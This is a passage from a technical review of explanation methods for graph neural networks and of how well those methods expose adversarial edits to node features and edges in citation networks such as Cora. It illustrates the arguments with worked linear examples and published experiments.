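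A feature mask may not measure how much each word contributed. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, for a model whose score is a sum of contributions from neighbours, the best set of edges under GNNExplainer's objective is exactly those whose gradient times input is positive. The same reasoning applies to features in the linear model. Without a size penalty, the best shared mask would keep words 1 and 2 and suppress words 4 and 5, increasing the lead from 0.97 to 1.14. Words 1 and 2 would both have a weight of 1, although word 1 contributed much more.

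Ying and colleagues measured accuracy only for edges. For features, they gave two examples, one with the atoms in a molecule and one with an artificial graph. In both, GNNExplainer highlighted the relevant features, while a gradient method gave high scores to irrelevant ones.

### What common software computes

Two widely used libraries, DGL and PyTorch Geometric, implement GNNExplainer differently from the paper. Both multiply the features by the mask, so suppressed values shrink towards zero. DGL uses one shared score per feature, as in the paper, while PyTorch Geometric lets the user choose what each score covers.

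| Version | What one feature score covers | Value of a suppressed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | one feature in all nodes of the explanation | random value from the data |
| DGL | one feature in all nodes near the target | zero |
| PyTorch Geometric, "common_attributes" | one feature in all nodes | zero |
| PyTorch Geometric, "attributes" | one feature in one node | zero |
| PyTorch Geometric, "object" | all features of one node together | zero |

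In PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain* module, the "attributes" mask gives every feature of every node its own score, although the documentation describes it as masking each feature across all nodes, which sounds like a shared score. An older version of the interface used the shared mask by default, while the current one applies no node mask unless the user asks for one. Studies that use GNNExplainer therefore need to specify the mask.

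Both libraries multiply by the mask, so neither can test the absence of a word. At the first step, PyTorch Geometric identifies entries that have no effect on the prediction and leaves them out of the size penalty. In a binary dataset, these entries always include absent words. DGL doesn't make this check, so an absent word still gets a score, which reflects only its random starting value and the penalties.

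Another problem is that the default settings leave the weights far from 0 and 1. Both libraries start each mask entry at a random number close to 0 and adjust it 100 times with Adam, a common optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam usually moves a number by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so an entry can move by about 1 in total. The software then converts the entry to a weight with the sigmoid function, which turns −1 into 0.27 and +1 into 0.73.

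In DGL's own example on Cora, the six printed feature scores lie between 0.26 and 0.30. The random starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, which alone is enough to spread the final scores of unimportant words from about 0.25 to 0.29. Small differences between scores may therefore be random. Running more steps or averaging over several runs should make the ranking more reliable.

The size penalties also differ. DGL averages the penalty over all features, so keeping one of Cora's 1,433 words adds about 0.0007 to it. PyTorch Geometric averages only over the entries that affect the prediction. If the nearby papers contain 100 words in total, each scored separately, keeping one adds 0.01. DGL might therefore keep a word with a small effect that PyTorch Geometric would drop.

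### GraphLIME's local regression

GraphLIME fits a simpler model to the GNN's predictions around the target node. It uses only the features of nodes within a few steps of the target and the class probabilities the GNN predicts for them, so it needs no gradients. It selects a few features whose differences between nodes match the differences between the predictions.

For each feature k, it builds a table K_k of how similar each pair of nodes is in that feature. Another table, L, records how similar their predictions are. After centring and scaling the tables, GraphLIME chooses non-negative coefficients β to minimise

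½ ‖L − Σ β_k K_k‖² + ρ Σ β_k.

The first term is small when the chosen features reproduce the pattern of predictions. The second term removes features that add little, and a larger ρ leaves fewer features. This method, called HSIC Lasso, can find nonlinear relationships. It returns one coefficient per feature for the whole neighbourhood.

GraphLIME's coefficients show which features vary with the predictions, not necessarily which features cause them. A word the GNN ignores can get a nonzero coefficient if it tends to occur in the same papers as a word the GNN uses. The sample is also small. If only 30 papers lie within two steps of the target, many of the 1,433 words will occur in none of them or in exactly the same papers as another word. Two words that both occur only in the target produce identical tables, so the regression cannot distinguish them.

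Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra's method, GLIME, instead creates altered copies of a node's features and fits a linear model to the results. Changing the features directly can separate words that always occur together in the neighbourhood.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are features, and the earnings are the model's output. If N is the set of n features and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the share of feature i is

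φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. This is the average effect of adding feature i when the features arrive in random order. In the example with words A and B, whichever word arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word arrives first half the time, so each gets 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

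Calculating each word's share of a prediction exactly requires the model's output for about a million combinations when there are 20 words, and Cora has 1,433. GraphSVX estimates the shares instead. It switches off random combinations of nodes and features, records the model's predictions, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimates. It produces one score per node and one per feature, but none for a particular feature in a particular neighbour.

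Like integrated gradients, Shapley values need a rule for replacing missing features. In the linear model, replacing a feature with 0 gives the same scores as gradient times input, while replacing it with its average can also give absent words nonzero scores.

### Zorro's sufficient sets

Zorro searches for a small set of nodes and features that is enough to keep the predicted class. To test a set, it fixes the selected entries at their actual values and replaces everything else with random values from the data. The set's fidelity is the share of random draws in which the prediction stays the same. Zorro starts with an empty set and, at each step, adds the node or feature that raises fidelity the most, until fidelity reaches a chosen threshold.

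Suppose Zorro keeps word 1 in all three papers of the five-word example, and each of the other words appears at random in 10% of papers. Word 1 contributes 0.72 to the lead, and the random words rarely outweigh it, so the prediction stays the same in more than 99% of draws. With a threshold of 95%, the search could stop there and leave out word 2, which contributed 0.42.

This makes explanations short, but it can hide a word that has the same effect as another. If words A and B are each enough on their own, the search needs only one, and an inspector would have to repeat the search without that word to find the other. The search also gives each feature a single yes or no that applies to all the selected nodes.

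### Explainers that cannot name a feature

Many explainers score only the graph's structure. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, note that most methods explain predictions with important subgraphs. PGExplainer trains a network to predict which edges matter, so it can explain new predictions without retraining. SubgraphX finds an important subgraph using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising options more often than others.

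Neither method can identify a specific feature. At best, they can identify a paper whose words an inspector should read. The table compares them with the feature explainers.

| Method | What it computes | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a tiny change | one feature in one node |
| Gradient times input | the gradient multiplied by the feature's value | one feature in one node |
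| Integrated gradients | average gradient multiplied by the change from a baseline | one feature in one node |
| GNNExplainer (original) | weights that preserve the prediction | one feature across the explanation |
| GraphLIME | coefficients of a local regression | one feature across the neighbourhood |
| GraphSVX | average effect of switching an input on | one feature or one node |
| Zorro | a small set that preserves the prediction | one feature across the selected nodes |
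| PGExplainer | importance of edges | one edge |
| SubgraphX | an important subgraph | a group of nodes |

Another approach is to build a model whose predictions are sums of separate feature contributions. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* for hypergraphs, where one edge can join more than two nodes. A small network turns each feature into a contribution, and the model adds these up over nearby nodes, so an inspector can read off the contribution of one feature in one neighbour. Feng and colleagues argue that explanations added after training are not guaranteed to reflect a model's true reasoning. But their approach requires replacing the model, so it cannot explain a GCN already in use.

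### How to judge an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, those features mattered, and the explanation was faithful in that sense. Another is to keep only the highest-scoring features and see whether the prediction stays the same, which measures whether they are sufficient. Sahoo and Mishra call the loss of accuracy in the first test Fid⁺ and the accuracy that remains in the second Fid⁻, so high values are good for both. Other work defines Fid⁻ as the share of predictions that change, so a low value is good.

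The two tests can give conflicting results. In the example with A and B, keeping only A preserves the output, but so does removing only A, so A would do well on sufficiency and badly on removal. Tests that count changed predictions can also miss large effects. Removing word 1 from all three papers in the five-word example reduces the lead from 0.97 to 0.25 without changing the prediction. Comparing the class probabilities before and after removal would show this drop.

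Both tests also depend on how they remove features. A paper with its 20 most important words missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and the GCN might change its prediction for that reason alone. Replacing the words with random values from the data reduces this problem, but the new combination of words may still be unusual.

Sparsity measures how much of the input an explanation leaves out. An explanation that keeps nearly every feature will almost always be sufficient, but it doesn't help an inspector. Comparisons should therefore keep the number of features the same, and include random scores, as *Probing GNN Explainers* does, to show how well an explainer could do by chance.

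The most direct test is to plant a feature that determines the answer and check whether the explainer ranks it highly. This assumes that the model uses the planted feature. If the model ignores it because other words are enough, a low score is correct, but the test counts it as a failure. Stability, meaning whether similar inputs or repeated runs give similar explanations, is a separate question.

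### A recent test of feature scores

GRAFT is one of the few recent studies to test feature scores directly. For each class, Sahoo and Mishra choose ten nodes that differ as much as possible, calculate integrated gradients for each, and average the absolute values. This produces one ranking of features per class, not an explanation of a single prediction. The evaluation covers 13 datasets, four kinds of network and five random seeds, for a total of 260 runs.

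In the planted-feature test, a new model was trained on data with an added binary feature, present in 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes. Across 11 combinations of dataset and network, the planted feature ranked first for its class in nine, second in one and third in one. It also often appeared among the top 20 features for other classes, including four of the other six on Cora.

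This is good evidence that integrated gradients can find a feature that a model relies on throughout a class, but weaker evidence that the method does better than counting words. Few words occur in 95% of the papers in a class, so a list of each class's most frequent words would probably have found the planted feature too.

Another of their tests compares the two approaches more directly by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the features each one selects. The table shows the resulting accuracy and, for GRAFT, the standard deviation over five seeds.

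| Dataset | GRAFT's features | Most frequent features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49.6% ± 2.8 | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 70.8% ± 2.7 | 78.4% | 88.1% |
| Photo | 68.6% ± 3.3 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Squirrel | 27.1% ± 0.9 | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| Cornell | 72.4% ± 2.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Actor | 35.6% ± 0.4 | 34.2% | 33.4% |

GRAFT did better than frequency on four of the six datasets, but the differences on Cora and Cornell are smaller than the standard deviations. GRAFT was clearly better on Squirrel and Actor, and frequency was clearly better on Coauthor-Physics. The test also measures how useful the features are to a different classifier, which is not quite the same as how much the GNN relied on them.

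In the sufficiency results, a GCN given only the top 20 features kept 79.3% of its accuracy on Cora and 67.4% on Citeseer. Across the four kinds of network, the figure for Cora ranged from 64.7% to 79.3%. A short list of features can therefore contain much of the information a model uses, but how much depends on the model.

GRAFT ranks words by the absolute values of their scores, so a word that counts against a class gets the same rank as one that supports it equally strongly. Taking absolute values also breaks completeness. Sahoo and Mishra say that the averaged scores add up to the average difference from the baseline, but this is true only if none of the original scores is negative. An inspector looking for the words that pushed a prediction towards the wrong class should keep the signs.

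### Are feature explanations less effective?

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, remark in a footnote that explanations by node features are "not as effective as graph structure". They give no experiment or source for this, and their work deals with edge explanations, so the remark is more a reason for their choice of subject than a finding.

The usual tests may overstate how useful structure is for explaining predictions. Ying and colleagues measured accuracy on artificial graphs in which a node's class depended largely on its place in the structure, and some of these graphs had no node features. Explanations based on features could not have done well on these graphs. Words matter much more in citation networks, as Kipf and Welling's results without the averaging step showed.

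In the linear model, edge explanations and feature explanations add up the same contributions in different ways, so neither is better in general. Scoring features is harder in one respect, because a Cora paper has about four edges but 1,433 possible words, so a word is much less likely than an edge to rank high by chance. Which comparison matters depends on what the inspector wants to find. A perfectly accurate edge explanation could identify the neighbour that changed a prediction, but the inspector would still have to check every word in that neighbour's text.

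## What an explanation shows after a feature attack

No published experiment seems to have measured how well explainers find altered node features, so we have to calculate what an inspector would see after a feature attack. The linear model gives exact answers for small examples, but these apply to a real GCN only to the extent that it behaves like the linear model.

### Why an explainer might find the attack

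An attacker and an explainer both look for the inputs that most affect a prediction. Fan and colleagues therefore reason that if added edges caused a wrong prediction, those edges must contribute heavily to it, so GNNExplainer should rank them highly and an expert could check a short list. They describe fooling the model and evading the explainer as goals that "essentially contradict each other". They expect feature changes to behave similarly but leave them to future work. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies the same reasoning to images and tests explainers by how well they identify the pixels an attacker altered.

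Some attacks use explanation methods, such as Wu and colleagues' integrated-gradients attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) presents another, aimed at whole-graph classifiers. It picks nodes with a class activation map, which scores how much each node contributes to a class, and then shifts the features with the largest gradients.

The overlap is only partial, however. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar has far more effect in the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.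 An attacker looks for the features where a small change would most affect the prediction, while most explainers report how much each feature contributed to the existing prediction.

An added word's contribution after the attack equals the gain the attacker got from adding it, so the two calculations agree. A deleted word is absent after the attack, so it contributes nothing.

### The five-word example after the flip

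In the five-word example, the attacker deleted words 1 and 2 from the target and added word 3, which raised the margin from −0.97 to +0.18. The margin is now the predicted class's lead over the original class, so a positive score supports the new prediction. An inspector who doesn't know the original class can try the runner-up in its place, since a small attack often leaves the original class close behind.

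The table shows three kinds of score for the altered data. It leaves out the words that neighbours a and b lack.

| Entry | What the attacker did | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from all ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, word 1 | deleted | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Target, word 2 | deleted | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Target, word 3 | added | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Target, word 4 (absent) | nothing | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
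| Target, word 5 (absent) | nothing | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Neighbour a, word 1 | nothing | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Neighbour a, word 4 | nothing | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Neighbour b, word 2 | nothing | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Neighbour b, word 5 | nothing | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |

Gradient times input ranks the added word first, with a score of +0.40, more than twice that of the next word supporting the prediction. Ancona and colleagues prove that four other methods give the same scores as gradient times input in a linear model: integrated gradients from a zero baseline, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT (which both pass scores back through the layers), and the removal of one feature at a time. Switching to any of these would therefore not change the result.

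The deleted words score 0, although deleting them produced 0.75 of the total shift of 1.15. Removing word 3 lowers the margin to −0.22 and restores the original prediction, so an inspector could easily mistake word 3 for the whole attack.

The plain gradient is the same before and after the deletions, because gradients in the linear model don't depend on the features. The three altered entries have the three largest gradients of all 15 entries in the example, but this only shows that an attack would do the most damage there, whether or not one has happened.

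GNNExplainer's original mask adds together all copies of a word. The totals for words 1 to 5 are now −0.27, −0.12, +0.40, +0.15 and +0.02. Without a size penalty, the best mask keeps words 3, 4 and 5 and suppresses words 1 and 2. Word 4, which the attack did not change, gets the same weight as word 3. The low weights for words 1 and 2 make them seem unimportant, although deleting them caused most of the attack's effect.

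### Finding deleted words

The zeros come from the choice of baseline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in images, where the black parts of a car can be very important but get a score of zero against a black baseline.

A baseline of all ones reverses this, giving the two deleted words the highest scores in the table. It works this well only because the table's vocabulary is tiny. A Cora paper that had 20 words and lost two lacks 1,415 words. If one in ten of these counts against the predicted class at least as strongly as a deleted word, the top of the list will hold about 140 words, nearly all of which were never in the paper. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared a range of baselines and found that none performed best everywhere.

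A missing rare word still gets a low score when an explanation method replaces values with samples from the data. For a linear model with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives a feature's Shapley value as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If word 1 occurs in 1 in 100 papers, its absence from the target scores 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045, while word 3, if equally rare, scores about 0.40.

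The score rises if the explainer accounts for which words occur together. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) replaces a missing value with its average given the known features. Suppose 60% of the papers that share the target's other words contain word 1. If the explainer considers word 1 last, its absence changes the expected margin by 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. A Shapley value averages over all orders, so the final score would differ. Accounting for the other words should distinguish a suspiciously absent word from the many words that nobody would expect in the paper.

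But it needs reliable estimates of which words occur together, and 2,708 papers may not be enough. It also relies on related words, which the attacker may have removed too. In the five-word example, the only word left in the target is the one the attacker added.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that the problem extends beyond artificial examples. In image networks, they found many internal units that respond more strongly when something is absent. In one test, they took the 100 images that activated each unit most and inserted a patch that the unit responded to least. In the VGG19 network, this lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. Standard integrated gradients failed to show such effects in their small test models.

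Checking only what is present can also leave part of a problem unsolved. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin images in which every benign lesion appeared beside a coloured patch. They then used explanations to stop the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The network still treated a missing patch as a sign of a malignant lesion, and it correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions that had patches. Correcting for both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43%.

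Their remedy is to explain the same class on inputs from other classes. An item whose absence supports the class will be present in some of those inputs, where it gets a negative score. On a citation network, the target's neighbours may already be such inputs. In the example, neighbour a still contains word 1, which scores −0.27, and neighbour b still contains word 2, which scores −0.12. Both words therefore count against the new prediction, and the inspector can see that the target has neither.

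GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, can be used in a similar way because it lets the user explain a class other than the predicted one. If the inspector chooses the original class, the best shared mask keeps words 1 and 2, because the neighbours' copies of them support that class. This result suggests an attack but doesn't prove one, since papers normally lack most of their neighbours' words. For example, two linked papers with 20 words each and six in common each lack 14 of the other's words without any attack.

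### Undoing the attack

Another kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, is the smallest change that would produce a different prediction. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations have the same formal definition as adversarial examples. A counterfactual search on a paper whose features were altered is therefore a new attack in the opposite direction.

In the five-word example, a single edit is enough to bring back the original class, and only three edits can do it:

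- Restoring word 1 lowers the margin to −0.27.
- Deleting word 3 lowers it to −0.22.
- Restoring word 2 lowers it to −0.12.

Each of these undoes one of the attacker's changes. With a real vocabulary, the search would probably select a word that was never in the paper instead. For example, adding a word with a weight difference of −1.5 lowers the margin by 0.75, more than restoring word 1 does.

Undoing any one change was enough, as expected if the attacker makes the edits with the largest gains first and stops as soon as the prediction flips. The last edit raised the margin from below zero to its final value, so its gain is larger than the final margin. The earlier edits had gains at least as large, so undoing any one edit brings the margin back below zero.

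The inspector can therefore test for added words by removing each word in turn and checking whether the prediction changes. In the example, only removing word 3 changes it. Removing word 4 from neighbour a leaves a margin of +0.03.

The attacker can defeat this test with one more edit. Adding word 4 to the target raises the margin to +0.43. Removing word 3 then leaves a margin of +0.03, and removing word 4 instead leaves +0.18, so neither word looks decisive. Gradient times input still ranks the two added words first and second. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to keep editing until it has used its whole budget, so it will often make such extra edits anyway.

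*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a stricter kind of explanation, called an abductive explanation. It is a minimal set of feature values that is sufficient for the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If an attack changes the predicted class without changing the model's weights or the links, any abductive explanation of the new prediction must contain at least one altered feature value. Otherwise, one could restore the original data without changing any value in the set, and the model would have to predict the new class for the original data, which it does not.

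The guarantee holds for nonlinear models and covers deletions, because the set can include the absence of a word. In the five-word example, the smallest sufficient set has five entries:

- the absence of word 1 from the target
- the absence of word 2 from the target
- the presence of word 3 in the target
- the absence of word 2 from neighbour a
- the absence of word 1 from neighbour b

The first three are the attacker's changes. For a real paper, though, the list would have to include every absent word that could change the prediction on its own. If one word in ten could do so, the list would have more than 100 entries for the target alone.

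Zorro's short lists don't have this guarantee, because they only have to preserve the prediction in most random draws. A random draw will rarely restore all the altered words, so a list could pass Zorro's test without containing any of them.

### Many small changes

A feature ranking is of little use when an attacker spreads the change over many real-valued features. In the earlier 1,000-feature example, each change of 0.01 contributed only 0.001, while word 1 in the five-word example contributed 0.45 to the original prediction.

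If a feature had a value of 1 before this attack, the size of its gradient times input would go from 0.100 to 0.101. The ranking would still depend almost entirely on the original values. Sahoo and colleagues similarly say that gradient times input emphasises large feature values and may miss subtle attributes, though they don't test this.

Every feature in the example is altered, so a short list of top features leaves out most of the attack. A list of 20 would contain only altered features, but together they account for only 0.02 of the total shift of 1.0, and restoring all 20 would lower the margin from +0.03 to +0.01.

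Concentrating the attack on fewer features makes it only slightly easier to see. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* limits how many features the attacker may shift. With 50 features instead of 1,000, each would have to move by 0.2 to have the same effect and would contribute 0.02, only a fifth of what an unaltered feature with a value of 1 contributes.

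Adding up the small scores may work better than ranking them. Suppose the features are normally close to zero, with random errors of about 0.01. Each contributes about 0.001 in either direction, and most of these contributions cancel, so their sum is usually around 0.03 in either direction. The attack pushes all the contributions in the same direction and moves the sum by 1.0, which would be easy to see. If the features normally vary by about 1, their contributions add up to around 3 in either direction, and a shift of 1.0 would not stand out.

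### Changes in neighbouring papers

In the original five-word example, an attacker who controlled only the neighbours could not flip the prediction. Suppose instead that the target starts with only word 2, so the margin is −0.52. The attacker deletes word 1 from neighbour a and adds word 3 to both neighbours. These edits raise the margin by 0.27, 0.24 and 0.16, to +0.15.

Gradient times input now gives these scores:

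| Paper | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Neighbour a | 0 | +0.24 (added) | +0.15 | 0 | +0.39 |
| Neighbour b | −0.12 | +0.16 (added) | 0 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| All papers | −0.42 | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

The two added words score highest among the words that support the prediction, but the inspector can see this only by reading each paper's scores separately. An explainer that scores only the target's own words would give word 2 a score of −0.30 and show no words that support the predicted class.

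That result could still be a useful clue. If a paper's own words all count against its predicted class, the support must come from its neighbours, and the inspector should look there next. But neighbours influence a GCN's predictions by design, so the same pattern can appear on an unaltered graph.

A high-scoring word in a neighbour may also be genuine even though the link to that neighbour is false. Wu and colleagues give an example from Cora-ML in which Nettack could change both words and edges. For a paper with three neighbours, it removed one edge, added two and changed no words. In their tests, changing features alone generally failed to flip predictions. An inspector who doesn't know the type of attack should therefore check the link to a suspicious neighbour as well as its words.

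### What changes in a nonlinear model

Some networks come close to the linear case. Ancona and colleagues found that the methods they compared gave equivalent results for a shallow network that classified film reviews by their words, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently. A two-layer GCN with word features may behave similarly, but this hasn't been shown for altered papers. In a much deeper image network, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong. Such errors would be a serious problem for an inspector who needs to separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it.

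When a nonlinear model saturates, an explanation can miss added words. If an attacker adds two words when either alone would have been enough, gradient times input gives both words a score of 0, while integrated gradients splits the effect between them. *Null importance* (2026) reports the same difference between the two methods on images.

The plain gradient can also miss deleted words in a nonlinear model, although it detected them in the linear one. Suppose a hidden value equals ReLU(A + B − 1.2), where A and B are each 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if not. With both words present, the result is 0.8. If the attacker deletes A, the input to ReLU is −0.2, so the result and its gradients are all 0. Judging by the gradient, a reader would conclude that restoring A has no effect, but restoring it would bring the result back to 0.8.

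The size of the scores depends on whether the explainer uses class scores or probabilities. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a GCN gave the wrong class a probability of 0.998 after a Nettack attack. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the margin multiplied by 0.998 × 0.002, or about 0.002. This shrinks all of that paper's scores equally, so their order stays the same. But if the inspector compared raw scores between papers, they would be least likely to suspect the most confident mistakes.

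The attacker chooses edits using the linear surrogate, and an edit with a large gain there may have almost no effect in the real GCN. An accurate explanation of the GCN gives such an edit a low score, so even a perfect explainer finds only those of the attacker's edits that affected the prediction.

### Importance is not evidence of tampering

Every prediction depends on some part of the input, so every explanation ranks some word highest, even without an attack. Before the attack, word 1 in the target scored 0.45, higher than the altered word, word 3, scored afterwards. An inspector could not tell from the size of the two scores which word had been altered.

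Even a test that catches every attack can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an inspector flags any paper whose prediction changes when one word is removed, and this flags every attacked paper and 5% of unaltered ones. If one paper in 1,000 has been attacked, the test would flag that paper and about 50 others, so about 2% of the flagged papers would have been attacked. Explanations are more useful when there is already a reason to think a prediction is wrong.

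A defender who has a pre-attack copy of the data can compare the two feature matrices to find every altered entry, including deletions and tiny shifts, without using an explainer. An explainer becomes useful when many entries have also changed for legitimate reasons, such as users editing their profiles.

In that case, the old version can serve as the baseline for integrated gradients. Unchanged entries then get 0, which is an advantage here. In the five-word example, the three altered entries would get 0.45, 0.30 and 0.40, which add up to the whole shift of 1.15. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero score. If a user had changed 40 words, this method would show which ones mattered to the prediction, but not whether the user had changed them honestly.

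### When the model has been retrained

Under poisoning, an explanation describes a model that the attacker may have changed. Suppose a target contained word 3 before the attack, when the word had a weight difference of 0.1. With an influence of 0.5, it contributed 0.05 to the margin. The attacker then adds word 3 to several labelled papers of class c′, and retraining raises its weight difference to 0.8. The word now contributes 0.40 and flips the prediction, although the target itself has not changed.

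The explanation correctly identifies word 3 as the reason for the prediction, but the attacker altered that word in other papers, not in the target. If those papers are more than two steps away, they don't appear in the target's explanation. The inspector would have to find out why the model learned such a high weight for the word, for example by retraining without the suspicious papers and comparing the scores.

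This problem doesn't arise when the attacker edits only papers too far from any labelled paper to affect training, because the explanation describes essentially the same model as before.

### Turning a score into a suspicion

To judge whether an important word is also suspicious, the inspector needs evidence from outside the explanation. The inspector could compare the paper with others in the predicted class. Ying and colleagues propose building a typical explanation for a class by choosing a central node, aligning the explanations of other nodes with it and taking a median. Their method deals with edges, which are difficult to align. Words should be easier to align, because column i refers to the same word in every paper.

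An attacker favours words that strongly indicate the new class, so an added word may look normal for that class. The comparison should therefore consider not only whether the top word is typical but also the balance of evidence, which could be more informative. In the five-word example, the scores supporting the original prediction added up to 1.14 before the attack, and those against it added up to 0.17. After the attack, the scores supporting the new prediction add up to 0.57, with one word supplying 70% of that total, and those against it add up to 0.39. A paper whose prediction depends so heavily on one word, with so much evidence against it, deserves a closer look, though a genuine paper on the border between two topics could have a similar profile.

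Co-occurrence adds evidence about whether a word fits the paper, rather than how it affects the prediction. In most of its tests on Cora, Jo and colleagues' LFO detector ranked about 6% of genuine entries as more suspicious than an altered one, or about one word in a paper with 20 words. If an explainer first reduces the paper to five words, four genuine and one altered, the expected number of genuine words ranked above the altered one falls to 4 × 0.06 = 0.24. This assumes that important words are no more likely than others to look out of place, and that the explainer has kept the altered word.

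To find deleted words, the inspector could score each absent word by multiplying the effect of restoring it by the probability that it belongs in the paper. Suppose restoring a deleted word would lower the margin by 0.45, and the word has a 60% chance of appearing in such a paper. Restoring an unrelated word would lower the margin by 0.75, but that word has only a 1% chance of appearing. The deleted word scores 0.27 and the unrelated word 0.0075, so the deleted word ranks higher, whereas ranking by effect alone would put the unrelated word first.

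Domain knowledge can then settle some cases. Fan and colleagues imagine financial experts using an explainer to find a few influential factors in a transaction that looks fraudulent, then judging those factors themselves. In a citation network, the inspector may be able to check the database entry against the published abstract. One abstract is quick to read even without an explainer, but an indirect attack could involve 30 papers with about 600 words in total. The inspector could use a ranking to decide which papers to open first.

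## Experiments on finding attacks through explanations

Without a direct test of explainers on altered words, the nearest evidence comes from experiments on added edges, planted subgraphs and altered images.

### GNNExplainer as an inspector of added edges

In the closest test, Fan and colleagues measured how highly GNNExplainer ranks edges that an attacker has added, but they did not change the words used as node features. They used the Cora, Citeseer and ACM datasets. ACM is a network of 3,025 papers in which an edge joins two papers by the same author.

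They trained a two-layer GCN on each network and then attacked 40 targets: the ten with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest and 20 chosen at random. The attacker could give each target as many new neighbours as it already had. To decide which wrong class to aim for, they first fooled the model with a simple gradient attack. They left out any target for which this failed, so the results describe targets already known to be vulnerable.

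GNNExplainer then scored the edges around each target, and the 15 highest-scoring edges formed the inspector's list. Fan and colleagues judged the list by four measures:

- Precision is the share of the listed edges that the attacker added.
- Recall is the share of the added edges that appear on the list.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.
- NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a high position. An added edge at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and NDCG is the total earned divided by the highest possible total.

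Suppose the attacker adds four edges and two of them appear on the 15-edge list, at ranks 3 and 10. Precision is 2/15, or 13%, recall is 50% and F1 is 21%. The two edges contribute 0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79 to the discounted gain, and four edges in the top four places would contribute 2.56, so NDCG is 31%. Even a list containing all four edges would have a precision of only 4/15, or 27%, so the low precision is partly due to the list's length.

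The table compares three attacks. FGA-T follows the gradients of the attacked model towards the chosen class. The random attack links the target to randomly chosen papers of that class.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success | Precision | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Random | 62.97% | 10.47% | 55.40% | 34.16% |
| Cora | Nettack | 100% | 12.78% | 63.83% | 36.47% |
| Cora | FGA-T | 100% | 16.08% | 72.75% | 43.41% |
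| Citeseer | Random | 55.52% | 9.96% | 63.80% | 39.21% |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 99.11% | 10.21% | 66.48% | 38.45% |
| Citeseer | FGA-T | 99.56% | 13.44% | 74.55% | 46.60% |
| ACM | Random | 63.66% | 9.26% | 34.05% | 36.68% |
| ACM | Nettack | 98.00% | 12.98% | 43.67% | 46.90% |
| ACM | FGA-T | 100% | 11.88% | 38.34% | 38.17% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer has the potential to find adversarial edges, but on the two citation networks it found Nettack's edges only slightly more often than random ones. On Citeseer, the random edges had the higher NDCG, and the 2.7-point difference in recall between Nettack and random edges could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviations appear to be about five percentage points.

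A shorter list suggests the same. Among the top five edges on Cora, recall was 27.03% for Nettack and 26.16% for random edges, and precision was slightly higher for random edges.

### How well a random list would do

Recall of 64% sounds high, but a target may have few edges to choose from. Take a paper with three neighbours and suppose that the attacker adds three more. If each of the six neighbours has three other neighbours, 24 edges lie within two steps of the target. A list of 15 edges drawn at random from these 24 would have the following average results:

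- precision of 12.5%
- recall of 62.5%
- NDCG of about 34%

All three are close to the results for Nettack on Cora. This doesn't prove that GNNExplainer did no better than chance, because real neighbourhoods vary greatly in size and the experiment averages over all of them. But Fan and colleagues don't report how a random ranking would have done on the same targets, so we can't tell from their figures how much the explainer contributed.

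The same problem affects a separate test in which Fan and colleagues chose 40 targets of each degree. NDCG was highest for targets with few neighbours, at around 0.4, which they describe as quite high. But if a target has one real neighbour and one added neighbour, each with three other neighbours, there are only eight edges, and ranking them at random gives an average NDCG of 0.49.

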